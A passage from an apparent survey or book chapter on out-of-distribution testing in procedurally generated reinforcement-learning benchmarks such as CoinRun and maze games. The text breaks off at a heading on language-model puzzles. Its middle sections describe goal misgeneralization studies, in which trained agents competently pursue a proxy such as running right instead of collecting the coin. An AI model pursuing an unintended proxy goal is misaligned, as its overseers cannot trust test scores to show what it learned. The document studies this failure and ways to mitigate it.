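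In pixel space, the convex hull of the training images excludes nearly every new image but includes some that the generator can never draw. For example, averaging two CoinRun training screenshots pixel by pixel gives a double exposure with two half-transparent characters. This image counts as interpolation because it lies exactly between two training images.

Generator parameters are more useful because an experimenter can check before training whether a test setting lies within the training ranges, and the answer is the same for every agent. But the answer still depends on which parameters the experimenter picks. Suppose an agent trains on mazes that are 10 cells wide and 40 high, and on others that are 40 wide and 10 high. If the parameters are width and height, a 25-by-25 maze lies halfway between them. If the parameters are width and area, the same maze lies outside the training ranges,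 because its area is 625 cells and every training maze has an area of 400.

Netanyahu and colleagues deliberately redescribe out-of-support inputs as unseen combinations of familiar parts, writing each input as a starting point plus a difference. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 5 and the test input is 7, which is out of support. It can be written as 4 plus 3, where 4 is a training input and 3 is a difference between training inputs, such as 1 and 4. Their method learns to predict from such pairs, and they prove that it works if the training pairs cover enough combinations and the true relationship has a suitably simple mathematical structure. They note that without such assumptions, unseen combinations can be as hard as any other out-of-support case.

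In Procgen the user can't see any of the parameters. Kirk and colleagues point out that a seed-based generator still has underlying factors, some continuous and some discrete, whose values are set by its random choices. One could in principle extract these factors from the code and check where each test level lies, but this takes considerable work.

The agent's internal representation seems the most relevant, because the network chooses its actions from it, so the agent treats two images identically if they produce the same internal numbers. However, each agent has its own representation, which changes during training, so a benchmark that compares agents can't use it to define out of distribution. A level can also look familiar in this representation because the network ignores a difference that matters. If a network has learned to ignore colour, a harmless blue crate and a deadly red one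 may produce the same internal numbers, and the agent will walk into the red one.

Materials science benchmarks have had a similar problem. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined more than 700 tests that would normally pass as out of distribution, such as predicting the energy of compounds containing a certain element after training only on compounds without it. In one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect, in 85% of these held-out-element tests. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68%. Li and colleagues inspected how the models' inputs represented the materials and found that most of the 700 tests used materials from regions that the training data covered well.

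The results also depended on how the models represented elements. Most of the models describe an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element can fall between others in the training data. A language model that read the element's name as text did worst in most of the held-out-element tests, perhaps because a model can't tell from a new name which elements it resembles. In the tests where models did badly, most test materials lay outside the training domain, and more data or longer training helped little or made the results worse. In CoinRun, by contrast, more levels from the same generator closed the generalization gap. Predicting energies is very different from playing games, but the study is a good reason to check how far test levels are from training levels before calling a test out of distribution.

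### Familiar levels with unfamiliar states

In reinforcement learning, unlike in image classification, an agent's own actions determine which states it meets, so it can meet unfamiliar states even on a level it has played many times. For example, an agent that has learned to cross a CoinRun level along the upper platforms may never have seen the ground below until it slips and falls. Switching the agent from sampled to greedy actions, as Keshari did, can also change which states it meets, even if the levels stay the same.

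Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions on the training levels has a non-zero chance of leading to it, whether or not the agent has ever visited it. If a test level starts in a reachable state, everything that can happen in it could also have happened in training. An agent that plays optimally from every reachable state would therefore play that test level optimally too, but one that plays optimally only along its usual route might not.

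In their experiments, an agent has to reach a goal in a small grid world of four rooms connected by doorways. They trained agents from 40 starting states and made two test sets of 40. For the reachable set, they moved and turned the agent but kept the goal and doorways of a training level. For the unreachable set, they took the same test states but changed the doorways to a layout that never occurred in training. No action can move a doorway, so an agent could not have reached these states in training, however it explored.

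The agents began by acting almost entirely at random and did so less over time. Weltevrede and colleagues varied the length of this decline from 50,000 steps to all 500,000 steps of training, and let the agents keep learning from all their past experience. Slower declines barely affected scores on the training levels. They improved scores on the reachable test set, as expected, but also on the unreachable one. To find out why, the researchers froze the early layers of the trained networks and retrained the rest on a narrow set of experience from near-optimal play. The agents that had explored more kept their advantage, so it seems to lie largely in the internal representation that the frozen layers had learned.

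Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, offer an explanation with a simple example. An agent in a cross-shaped grid world has to move from the end of one arm to the centre. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour. An agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to choose its action by colour. If it also visits the other arms, it sees all 16 pairings of colour and arm, and colour no longer predicts the right action. In their experiment, a standard PPO agent learned all four levels perfectly but failed to generalize to an unseen background colour, while an agent trained on the additional states did generalize.

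More exploration can also hurt learning, however, because many algorithms estimate how much reward will follow from each state, and these estimates can be poor for states that the agent visits only while exploring. The 2024 paper therefore proposes Explore-Go. The agent starts each training episode by exploring for a random number of steps, ignoring reward, and then plays normally from wherever it ends up. It learns only from the normal play. Explore-Go raised test scores for two algorithms in the four-room world, with 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels, and it also raised scores in a first-person maze from the game *Doom*. Another method that kept exploring throughout training covered more states than Explore-Go in the four-room world, but its reward estimates were less accurate and its test scores were lower. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not fully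 isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and most of their tasks involve reaching a particular place.

In both papers, the researchers regard their unreachable test states as in-distribution. An unreachable state is one that the agent could not have met on its training levels, whereas an out-of-support level is one that the generator could not have made. A CoinRun level's layout and background stay fixed during an episode, so nearly every unseen seed must start in a state that was unreachable in training. Calling the 8.72 in the opening example "only interpolation" therefore understates the agent's achievement, because the score comes almost entirely from situations that the agent could not have encountered before.

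### Hard cases

Whether a test is out of distribution depends on how the experimenter selects the levels, so a single level is not enough to tell. A level with the 1% trap from the previous section is ordinary in a same-generator test, but a test made up only of such levels is out of distribution, even though the generator can make every one of them.

A level can be inside a generator's support even if the generator will almost never produce anything like it. For example, a generator that fills each cell of a 13-by-13 grid with wall or floor by tossing a coin can produce every maze of that size, including any that a person might draw, but the chance of each one is about 1 in 10⁵¹. Some of the hand-made mazes that researchers use as tests are inside the training generator's support in this weak sense, but the agent is very unlikely to have trained on anything with their regular corridors and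 long dead ends.

A recoloured level can require exactly the same actions as the original. *Explore-Go* (2024) uses a level with a changed background as its example of an unreachable task, and the PPO agent in the cross-shaped world failed on this kind of change. Whether the test was out of distribution depends on how the generator chooses colours, even though the agent's experience would be the same in either case. If the training colours were four random draws from a large palette that includes the test colour, the new level is in-distribution and the failure is a sampling problem, which more training levels could fix. If the generator only ever uses those four colours, the new level is outside the generator's support, and adding seeds would never produce the missing colour.

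Levels can also combine familiar parts in new arrangements. Suppose a generator builds each level as a sequence of five sections, choosing each at random from ten types. There are 100,000 possible arrangements, so 200 training levels cover at most 0.2% of them, and nearly every test level is new as a whole. But each of the 100 possible pairs of neighbouring sections appears about eight times on average in the training levels. Of the 1,000 possible runs of three sections, at least 400 never appear. An agent that only needs to look one section ahead will find almost nothing new in the test levels, but one that has to plan three sections ahead will often face sequences that were not in the training levels.

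All these arrangements are in-distribution because the generator can produce any of them. If it had a rule against placing a saw directly after a chasm, a level with that sequence would be out of support, even if the agent had encountered many saws and chasms. Kirk and colleagues would call this combinatorial interpolation, and they warn that it is difficult to verify that a combination is new in games like Procgen. A user who can choose only the seed can't request the forbidden sequence and may not know that the rule exists.

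## What every generated level has in common, and why unseen seeds cannot reveal it

A feature shared by all of a generator's levels can hide what an agent has learned. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right end, so a policy that heads for the coin and a policy that just heads right will both collect it. The coin is in the same place in levels from unseen seeds, so a score on those levels can't show which policy an agent has learned.

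The same goes for any property that all of a generator's levels share. If two policies, π₁ and π₂, differ only on levels without the property, they act identically on every level the generator can make. Then R_p(π₁) = R_p(π₂), and testing on any number of unseen seeds cannot distinguish them. On levels without the property, one policy could earn the maximum return and the other nothing.

Real policies rarely match this description exactly. An agent that heads for the coin and one that heads right may jump a chasm differently, so their scores may differ a little. But that difference would come from how well they jump, and no one could tell from it which agent was heading for the coin.

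The two policies also earn the same reward during training, so the reward does not favor either one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the outcome then depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some rules more readily than others.

### Moving the coin

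*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) trained CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million timesteps, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since Cobbe and colleagues had found that 10,000 training levels were enough to close the generalization gap in Procgen games.

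Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. They contrast it with capability failure, in which the agent falls into chasms or gets stuck. Both produce low returns, so a low score on a shifted test is not enough to tell which one occurred.

The researchers separate the two formally by asking whether an agent's path is more probable under a model of goal-seeking agents or under a model of policies with no goal. They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid world. The method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-seeking agent had produced the paths that led to the goal's old position, and about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they crossed a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun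 they relied on watching the agents. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

The CoinRun agents could have learned either to move right or to approach the wall that normally stands next to the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to rely on different features, and neither relied mainly on the coin. On an ordinary seed, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end of the level are all in the same place.

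Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different algorithm, ten training runs and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as in the original experiment. All of those levels had the coin at the end, and the agents still typically ran past coins in the middle of a level. When the researchers made the coin invisible, average reward barely changed, so the agents had apparently been collecting moved coins only when they happened to run into them.

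Such accidents are common enough to make the score on moved coins misleadingly high. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that chose at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right.

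With this many test levels, the difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, which would help it run into more coins without heading for them. In one of their examples, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have slightly influenced those agents.

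### Corners, colours and keys

The coin's fixed position was part of CoinRun's original design. In their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues deliberately gave the training levels a shared property. For example, Procgen's maze game normally puts a piece of cheese at a random spot, and they changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they tested the agent with randomly placed cheese, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

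In a second maze experiment, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, so the agent could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the only path to the gem led through the line. Yellow and the line shape always appeared together in training, so unseen mazes from the same generator could not have revealed this preference.

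The evidence so far is mixed on whether the type of network predicts such preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, 12 of them on a single goal object and 96 on one goal followed by another. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including objects with colours and shapes absent from training. Their agents relied on shape more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result, though both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for images. Langosco and colleagues tried only one pair of objects, so their 89% may reflect those two objects more than a general preference for colour.

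The agents' choices were far from random, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object, much like a chess rating, leaving some pairs of objects out of the fit. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the left-out pairs.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Two agents that finish training on the same goal may therefore choose differently between other objects, depending on what each pursued earlier. New mazes from the final stage contain only the final goal, so agents that both reach it reliably will score about the same on them.

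The property that levels share can also be a ratio between objects. In a game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Heist, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

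In an example from Shah and colleagues, the shared property was the behaviour of the agent's partner. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and whenever it had a partner in training, the partner knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers gave it a partner that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent still followed and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the negative rewards. Another team had built the agent for a different purpose, so, as in the CoinRun case, nobody had designed the training environment to produce this failure.

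Even episode length can matter. In another of their games, an agent collects apples, which earn reward, and shields, which protect it from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps. More test levels with 25-step episodes would not have revealed the difference.

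### When a few levels break the rule

The simplest remedy is to add training levels that lack the shared property. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, and that more randomization helped further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could collect coins anywhere in the level.

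A 2% share of unusual levels is much less useful in a test. Suppose 2% of a generator's levels have a randomly placed coin, and a policy that ignores the coin succeeds on all the others. If it misses 44.5% of the moved coins, like the baseline of Armstrong and colleagues, its average success falls by

0.02 × 0.445 = 0.0089,

or about 0.9 percentage points. This probably overstates the cost of ignoring the coin, since the baseline also lost some coins by dying on the way. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring average success to within 0.9 points with 95% confidence takes about 23,000 test levels. Even then, the researcher would see a success rate of 99.1%, which gives no reason to suspect that the agent ignores coins.

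The same levels have a large effect in training because the agent encounters them repeatedly. If a CoinRun episode takes between 50 and 500 timesteps, 200 million timesteps allow between 400,000 and 4 million episodes, of which 8,000 to 80,000 would have a moved coin. Going to the coin increases reward in those episodes and doesn't reduce it in the rest, so over time the updates should favour it. A researcher who adds such levels to training still needs a separate test with moved coins to find out whether the change worked.

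*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the arithmetic as a theorem. In the paper, a proxy goal is an unintended goal that training rewards almost as well as the intended one, and a level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing and returns run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible.

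Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the policy that pursues the proxy. If the agent then moves to a setting where a share β of levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy lowers the return by more than C on each, the policy falls short of the best possible return by more than βC. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

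Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world games, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, to see what agents learn in training. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either one. The third is a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every agent on levels from a generator that made mostly distinguishing ones.

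With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore may not be enough in other games.

The researchers also tested the agents on levels where the proxy and the true goal coincide. In both cheese games, agents got high returns on these levels, whatever share of their training levels distinguished the two goals. This included agents that went to the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere. If 1% of the generator's levels distinguished the goals, a same-generator test would consist almost entirely of levels on which all these agents do well.

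### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

If distinguishing levels are rare, a training method can select them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues select levels by regret, which is the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere. Training on high-regret levels will therefore show the agent more and more levels with the cheese outside the corner, until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

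The ideal version of this method, minimax expected regret, selects the policy whose regret is smallest under the level distribution that is worst for that policy. If the agent can observe the whole level, a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return on every distribution over the levels considered. Goal misgeneralization can therefore lower that policy's return by at most ε under any shift among those levels.

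Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations. One keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small changes to stored ones. In the corner game, both prevented goal misgeneralization when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact maximum return for each level, it was robust in all three games at every share they tried above zero, even 0.001%.

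In most applications nobody knows the best possible return, so the method has to estimate it. The more realistic versions used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. This worked poorly in keys and chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance on levels with few chests. The estimate can then be far too low, which makes the agent's regret look small on the levels it most needs to practise. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

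A harder limit applies when every generated level has the shared property, because there are then no distinguishing levels to find, however well the method estimates regret. ACCEL still succeeded in some experiments that started without distinguishing levels, but only when its edits, such as moving the cheese, could create ones that the original generator could not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct on such unusual levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions can be wrong there.

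Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without any reward from levels that break the rule. Their agent first recorded the first 50 timesteps of 50 levels with moved coins. The ACE algorithm compared these recordings with the training data and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person chose the second, and the agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps on moved-coin levels. Its reward was its own estimate of when it had reached the coin. It then collected 71.70% of moved coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued both goals, without a person choosing between them, collected 65.42%.

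These are real improvements, but the ACE agent practised on moved-coin levels and the standard agent did not, so the comparison is uneven and the result is not zero-shot. The result is also hard for others to check because ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked.

### Did the agent make a mistake?

One could object that the agents in these experiments did nothing wrong, because every reward they received was consistent with both goals and nothing indicated which one the researchers intended. Langosco and colleagues concede this for the coloured objects, where choosing the gem is a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback in goal misgeneralization as underspecified rather than incorrect.

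The objection is weaker for CoinRun, because the game's reward rule also covers moved coins. The coin is worth 10 points wherever it lies and the end wall is worth nothing, so an agent that runs past the coin has done badly by the rule used in training. But the agent learned only from the rewards it received, and a rule that rewarded reaching the end of the level would have produced the same rewards, so it is fair to say that the agent made no error in learning.

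That defence of the agent does not extend to the test, because people use test scores to decide what an agent has learned. Collecting the coin on 98% of unseen levels shows only that the agent collects coins that lie at the right-hand end. A researcher who sees that score will naturally but wrongly conclude that the agent has learned to collect coins wherever they are, and another 10,000 unseen seeds would only make the researcher more confident. More levels of the same kind cannot reveal which of the two goals the agent learned, because their rewards distinguish the goals no better than the training rewards did.

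A more serious difficulty is that any set of levels has countless properties in common, and most of them are harmless. For example, all CoinRun levels have the same gravity, which doesn't matter if the agent will only be used in CoinRun. A shared property causes trouble only if the agent relies on it and it doesn't hold where the agent is used. Shah and colleagues note that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so these examples are poor evidence of how common it is. They suggest measuring what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they change.

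They also point out that it is hard to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter. A researcher has to think of moving the coin before testing what happens when it moves. An alternative is to inspect the policy itself, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does in a case study. Its method, SYMPOL, learns a policy as a decision tree, a branching series of questions about what the agent sees. In the training environment, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved, and the agent solved the task consistently. The study argues that a person can spot goal misgeneralization by reading the tree, without designing complicated tests. This is feasible for a small tree in a grid world, but the image networks that play CoinRun are much harder to read. The study also included test environments with a randomly placed goal and lava in varying positions.

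## Testing on parameter values and combinations left out of training

Langosco and colleagues had to change CoinRun's code to show that their agents ignored the coin, because no seed would have moved it. A generator with adjustable parameters makes such tests routine. The researcher trains the agent on some parameter values and tests it on values left out of training. If the score falls, the researcher knows what was different, such as wider mazes or a more slippery floor.

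### What a seed cannot select

In RandomMazes, the maze game from the 2019 CoinRun paper, the user can choose only the seed. The generator draws the width of each square maze at random, from 3 to 25 squares, so any large training set contains mazes of every width, as does any large test set. Cobbe and colleagues could measure how well agents did on new mazes, but they would have had to alter the generator to test agents on mazes wider than any in training.

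Kirk and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of benchmarks that offer only a seed. Researchers can vary only the number of training levels, so such a benchmark measures overall generalization and is little help to someone working on one particular failing. A laborious workaround is to generate many mazes, sort them by width, then train on widths up to 15 and test on widths from 16 to 25. But each property needs its own measuring code, and sorting can't produce a maze 31 squares wide because the generator never makes one.

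Kirk and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks combine random generation, for variety, with factors the researcher controls. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify an entire level in a description language or leave any part of it to the random generator. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 use seed-based generation, and several of those also have controllable factors.

### A maze test with two factors

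Suppose a maze generator has two parameters, the width of the maze and the wall density, which is the share of squares that are wall. The seed decides where the walls, the agent and the goal go, and the generator redraws any maze in which the agent can't reach the goal. With six widths and six densities there are 36 settings, which a researcher could divide like this:

| Width | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
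|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | train | new pair | between | train | train | beyond |
| 13 | train | train | between | train | new pair | beyond |
| 17 | between | between | between | between | between | beyond |
| 21 | new pair | train | between | train | train | beyond |
| 25 | train | train | between | new pair | train | beyond |
| 33 | beyond | beyond | beyond | beyond | beyond | beyond |

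The agent trains on 5,000 levels from each of the 12 settings marked "train", 60,000 in all. RandomMazes agents needed about that many to nearly close their generalization gap. With far fewer levels, ordinary overfitting could explain a poor score on the held-out settings.

Each of the 36 settings then gets 1,000 test levels from fresh seeds, enough to measure a fixed policy's success rate in each setting to within about 4 percentage points. This gives 12,000 levels for a same-generator test, 9,000 for interpolation, 4,000 for unseen combinations and 11,000 for extrapolation. Of the extrapolation levels, 5,000 are only wider than any in training, 5,000 are only denser, and 1,000 are both.

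The four unseen combinations in the table have the same average width (17) and density (20%) as the 12 training combinations, so they should be about as hard. If the researcher had held back the four widest and densest combinations instead, the test levels would have been harder as well as new.

It is also a fairly easy test, because the agent sees every trained width with three different densities. Suppose training varied the width only at 10% density and varied the density only at width 9. The agent would never see a maze that was both wide and dense, and would have no chance to learn that the two can vary independently. Kirk and colleagues expect every kind of generalization to be harder after such training.

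Fixed limits in the game can also affect the results. RandomMazes ends an episode after 500 timesteps, but a 33-by-33 maze has 1,089 squares. An agent that explores large mazes as well as small ones could still run out of time, so the time limit should grow with the maze.

### Early benchmarks with held-out values

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk. Each task had two or three physical parameters that could vary. The default version kept them fixed, the random version drew each one from a range around its default, and the extreme version drew each one from the intervals just outside that range. For the walking robot, the power of the joints was 0.90 in the default version, 0.70 to 1.10 in the random version, and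 either 0.50 to 0.70 or 1.10 to 1.30 in the extreme version. The extreme version puts every parameter out of range at once, so it corresponds to the single setting in the maze table with width 33 and density 35%.

Packer and colleagues trained agents on each version for 15,000 episodes and tested them on all three, with 1,000 test episodes for each of the nine pairings. They counted an episode as a success if the agent met a goal, such as walking 20 metres. Their extrapolation score combines three of the pairings (default to random, default to extreme and random to extreme) in a geometric mean. These are the success rates for three algorithms with a simple feed-forward network, in percent, averaged over the six tasks:

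| Algorithm | Default to default | Random to random | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

A2C is another standard algorithm, and EPOpt is an addition that makes an agent learn mainly from its worst episodes. Packer and colleagues call the middle column interpolation, but its test environments come from the same generator as the training ones. PPO scored 22 points lower on extrapolation than in that column. Results varied widely by task. A2C's extrapolation success rate was 94% on pole balancing, while PPO's was 10% on a one-legged hopping robot, compared with 40% in the random version.

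EPOpt-PPO had the best same-generator score and A2C the best extrapolation score, though the second difference is small relative to the variation between runs.

The size of the fall in these scores is less informative than it seems, because some of it was built into the test. Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. Two of the three pairings behind the extrapolation score use agents trained on the default version. Packer and colleagues also point out that difficulty depends on the parameters. For instance, a long, light pole is harder to balance.

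Difficulty is less of a problem when the held-out factor is visual. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game from 2019, generates its level layouts at random but lets researchers control their visual features and, to some extent, their complexity. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some visual themes and test it on another. Changing the theme doesn't change the moves a room requires, so an agent that had learned to ignore decoration would perform just as well, unless the new theme made obstacles harder to see. Themes also have no natural order, which makes a new theme the kind of test that Kirk and colleagues expect to be hardest.

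### Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity

With most other factors, an agent may score lower on the test levels because it fails to generalize, because those levels are harder, or both. Wide mazes, for example, have longer routes and more wrong turnings than narrow ones, so an agent might do worse on them however many it had trained on. To measure how much of the drop is due to difficulty, the researcher can train a second agent on the test distribution, with the same algorithm, number of levels and training time.

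Let p be the original training distribution and q the test distribution. Agent A trains on p and agent B trains on q. The researcher scores both on unseen seeds, because B's score on its own training levels would include whatever it had memorized. A's fall in score then splits into two parts:

R_p(A) − R_q(A) = [R_p(A) − R_q(B)] + [R_q(B) − R_q(A)].

The first bracket measures difficulty, because it remains even for an agent trained on q. The second is what A loses by not training on q. B's score serves as a ceiling for A's.

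Suppose A succeeds on 92% of new levels from its training settings. The researcher tests it at width 33 and at density 35%, and trains a separate B for each. With invented success rates, in percent, the results might be:

| Test levels | A | B | A's fall | Due to difficulty | Due to unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 33 | 61 | 70 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Density 35% | 75 | 91 | 17 | 1 | 16 |

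A's score falls by 31 points on wide mazes and by 17 on dense ones. Most of the 31-point fall would also affect an agent trained on wide mazes, while nearly all of the 17-point fall comes from A's lack of experience with dense ones. The larger fall therefore doesn't show that A generalizes worse to wide mazes than to dense ones.

The ceiling holds only for one algorithm and one training budget. If the levels in q are very hard, an agent trained on them from scratch may seldom reach the goal and so learn little. B could then score lower than A, making the second bracket negative. It may be better to train B on a mixture of p and q, so that it can learn basic skills on the easier levels, and to extend training so that it still gets as much practice on q.

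Packer and colleagues had the data for this comparison, since one of their nine pairings uses the extreme version for both training and testing. None of their three summary scores includes that pairing.

A check that takes less work is to test on easier levels. If an agent trained on widths from 9 to 25 does worse at width 5, difficulty is an unlikely explanation. Testing at many points instead of one also helps. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) tested agents that plan ahead in grid worlds, on in-distribution tasks and on out-of-distribution tasks over a range of difficulties and world sizes. Testing over such a range can show whether scores decline gradually as the tasks get harder or drop as soon as they leave the training distribution. Zhao reports that agents generalized significantly better outside their training tasks when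 an attention mechanism limited their planning to the relevant parts of the scene. All the agents faced the same tasks, so difficulty alone can't explain the advantage.

### Mazes with a hundred times as many positions

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of maze size from the effect of unfamiliarity. They tested two networks that earlier teams had trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. Each network takes in an image of a maze with the start and end marked, and outputs an image of the route. Both were trained on 50,000 mazes that measured 9 by 9 squares, including the walls. The networks apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so a user can give them more repetitions on larger mazes without further training.

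Knutson and colleagues tested both networks, DT-Net and PI-Net, on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, up to 99 by 99. A 9-by-9 maze has 25 positions connected by corridors, and a 99-by-99 maze has 2,500. With 3,000 repetitions, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 by 59, but its accuracy declined on larger mazes.

Every training maze also started at a dead end, as did the mazes in earlier tests. When Knutson and colleagues let the start be anywhere, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 94% for PI-Net and to 72% for DT-Net. The failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes, and it rose with the number of openings next to the start.

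Difficulty does not explain this fall well. A small maze with two ways out of the start is hardly harder than one with a single way out, and DT-Net had solved mazes with a hundred times as many positions. A researcher who varied only the size, as earlier work had done, could reasonably have concluded that DT-Net had learned a general method for solving mazes. Success on one held-out factor may not predict success on another.

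DT-Net had learned something close to a general method for solving mazes, but it apparently matched that method only on mazes with the kind of start it trained on. The method is to fill in every dead end, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the route is left. Knutson and colleagues ran this procedure on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, some with loops, and DT-Net's output matched the result in 98.8% of them, including many where the procedure gives a wrong answer. But DT-Net often failed when the start was not a dead end, even though filling dead ends works wherever the start is.

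### When training implies no answer

DT-Net's performance on mazes with loops is less clearly a failure. The training mazes had no loops, so each had only one route. Knutson and colleagues removed walls at random, which created alternative routes, and counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest route. DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as loops became more common, and extra repetitions didn't help. Its answers typically included whole loops. Filling dead ends would also leave whole loops in the answer, because a loop has no dead ends.

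As with the yellow gem and the red line, one could object that training never determined the right answer. Three rules (mark the only route, mark the shortest route, and mark everything that isn't part of a dead end) produce the same picture for every training maze and differ only when a maze has loops. More generally, Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to extrapolate correctly to entirely unseen values. They think this requires something more, such as prior knowledge, built-in assumptions about how levels vary, or an agent that adapts during the episode.

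This objection doesn't apply to the failures with a new start position, because a maze with a single route has one correct answer wherever the start is. A researcher can work out which held-out values it does apply to before running the test by listing the simple rules that fit all the training levels. If those rules all give the same answer on the test levels, a failure is a failure to generalize. Otherwise, the test shows which rule the network learned, which is still useful to anyone who plans to use the network on mazes with loops.

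Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes with some loops. At the lowest setting above zero, the generator removed each remaining wall between neighbouring positions with a probability of 1%. A maze of this size has 16 such walls, so about 15% of the training mazes would have contained a loop (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Accuracy over the whole range of test mazes rose sharply, especially for DT-Net, which supports the view that the original networks had lacked information about loops. But as the share of loops in training increased, the networks got worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any known procedure.

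### Generated puzzles for language models

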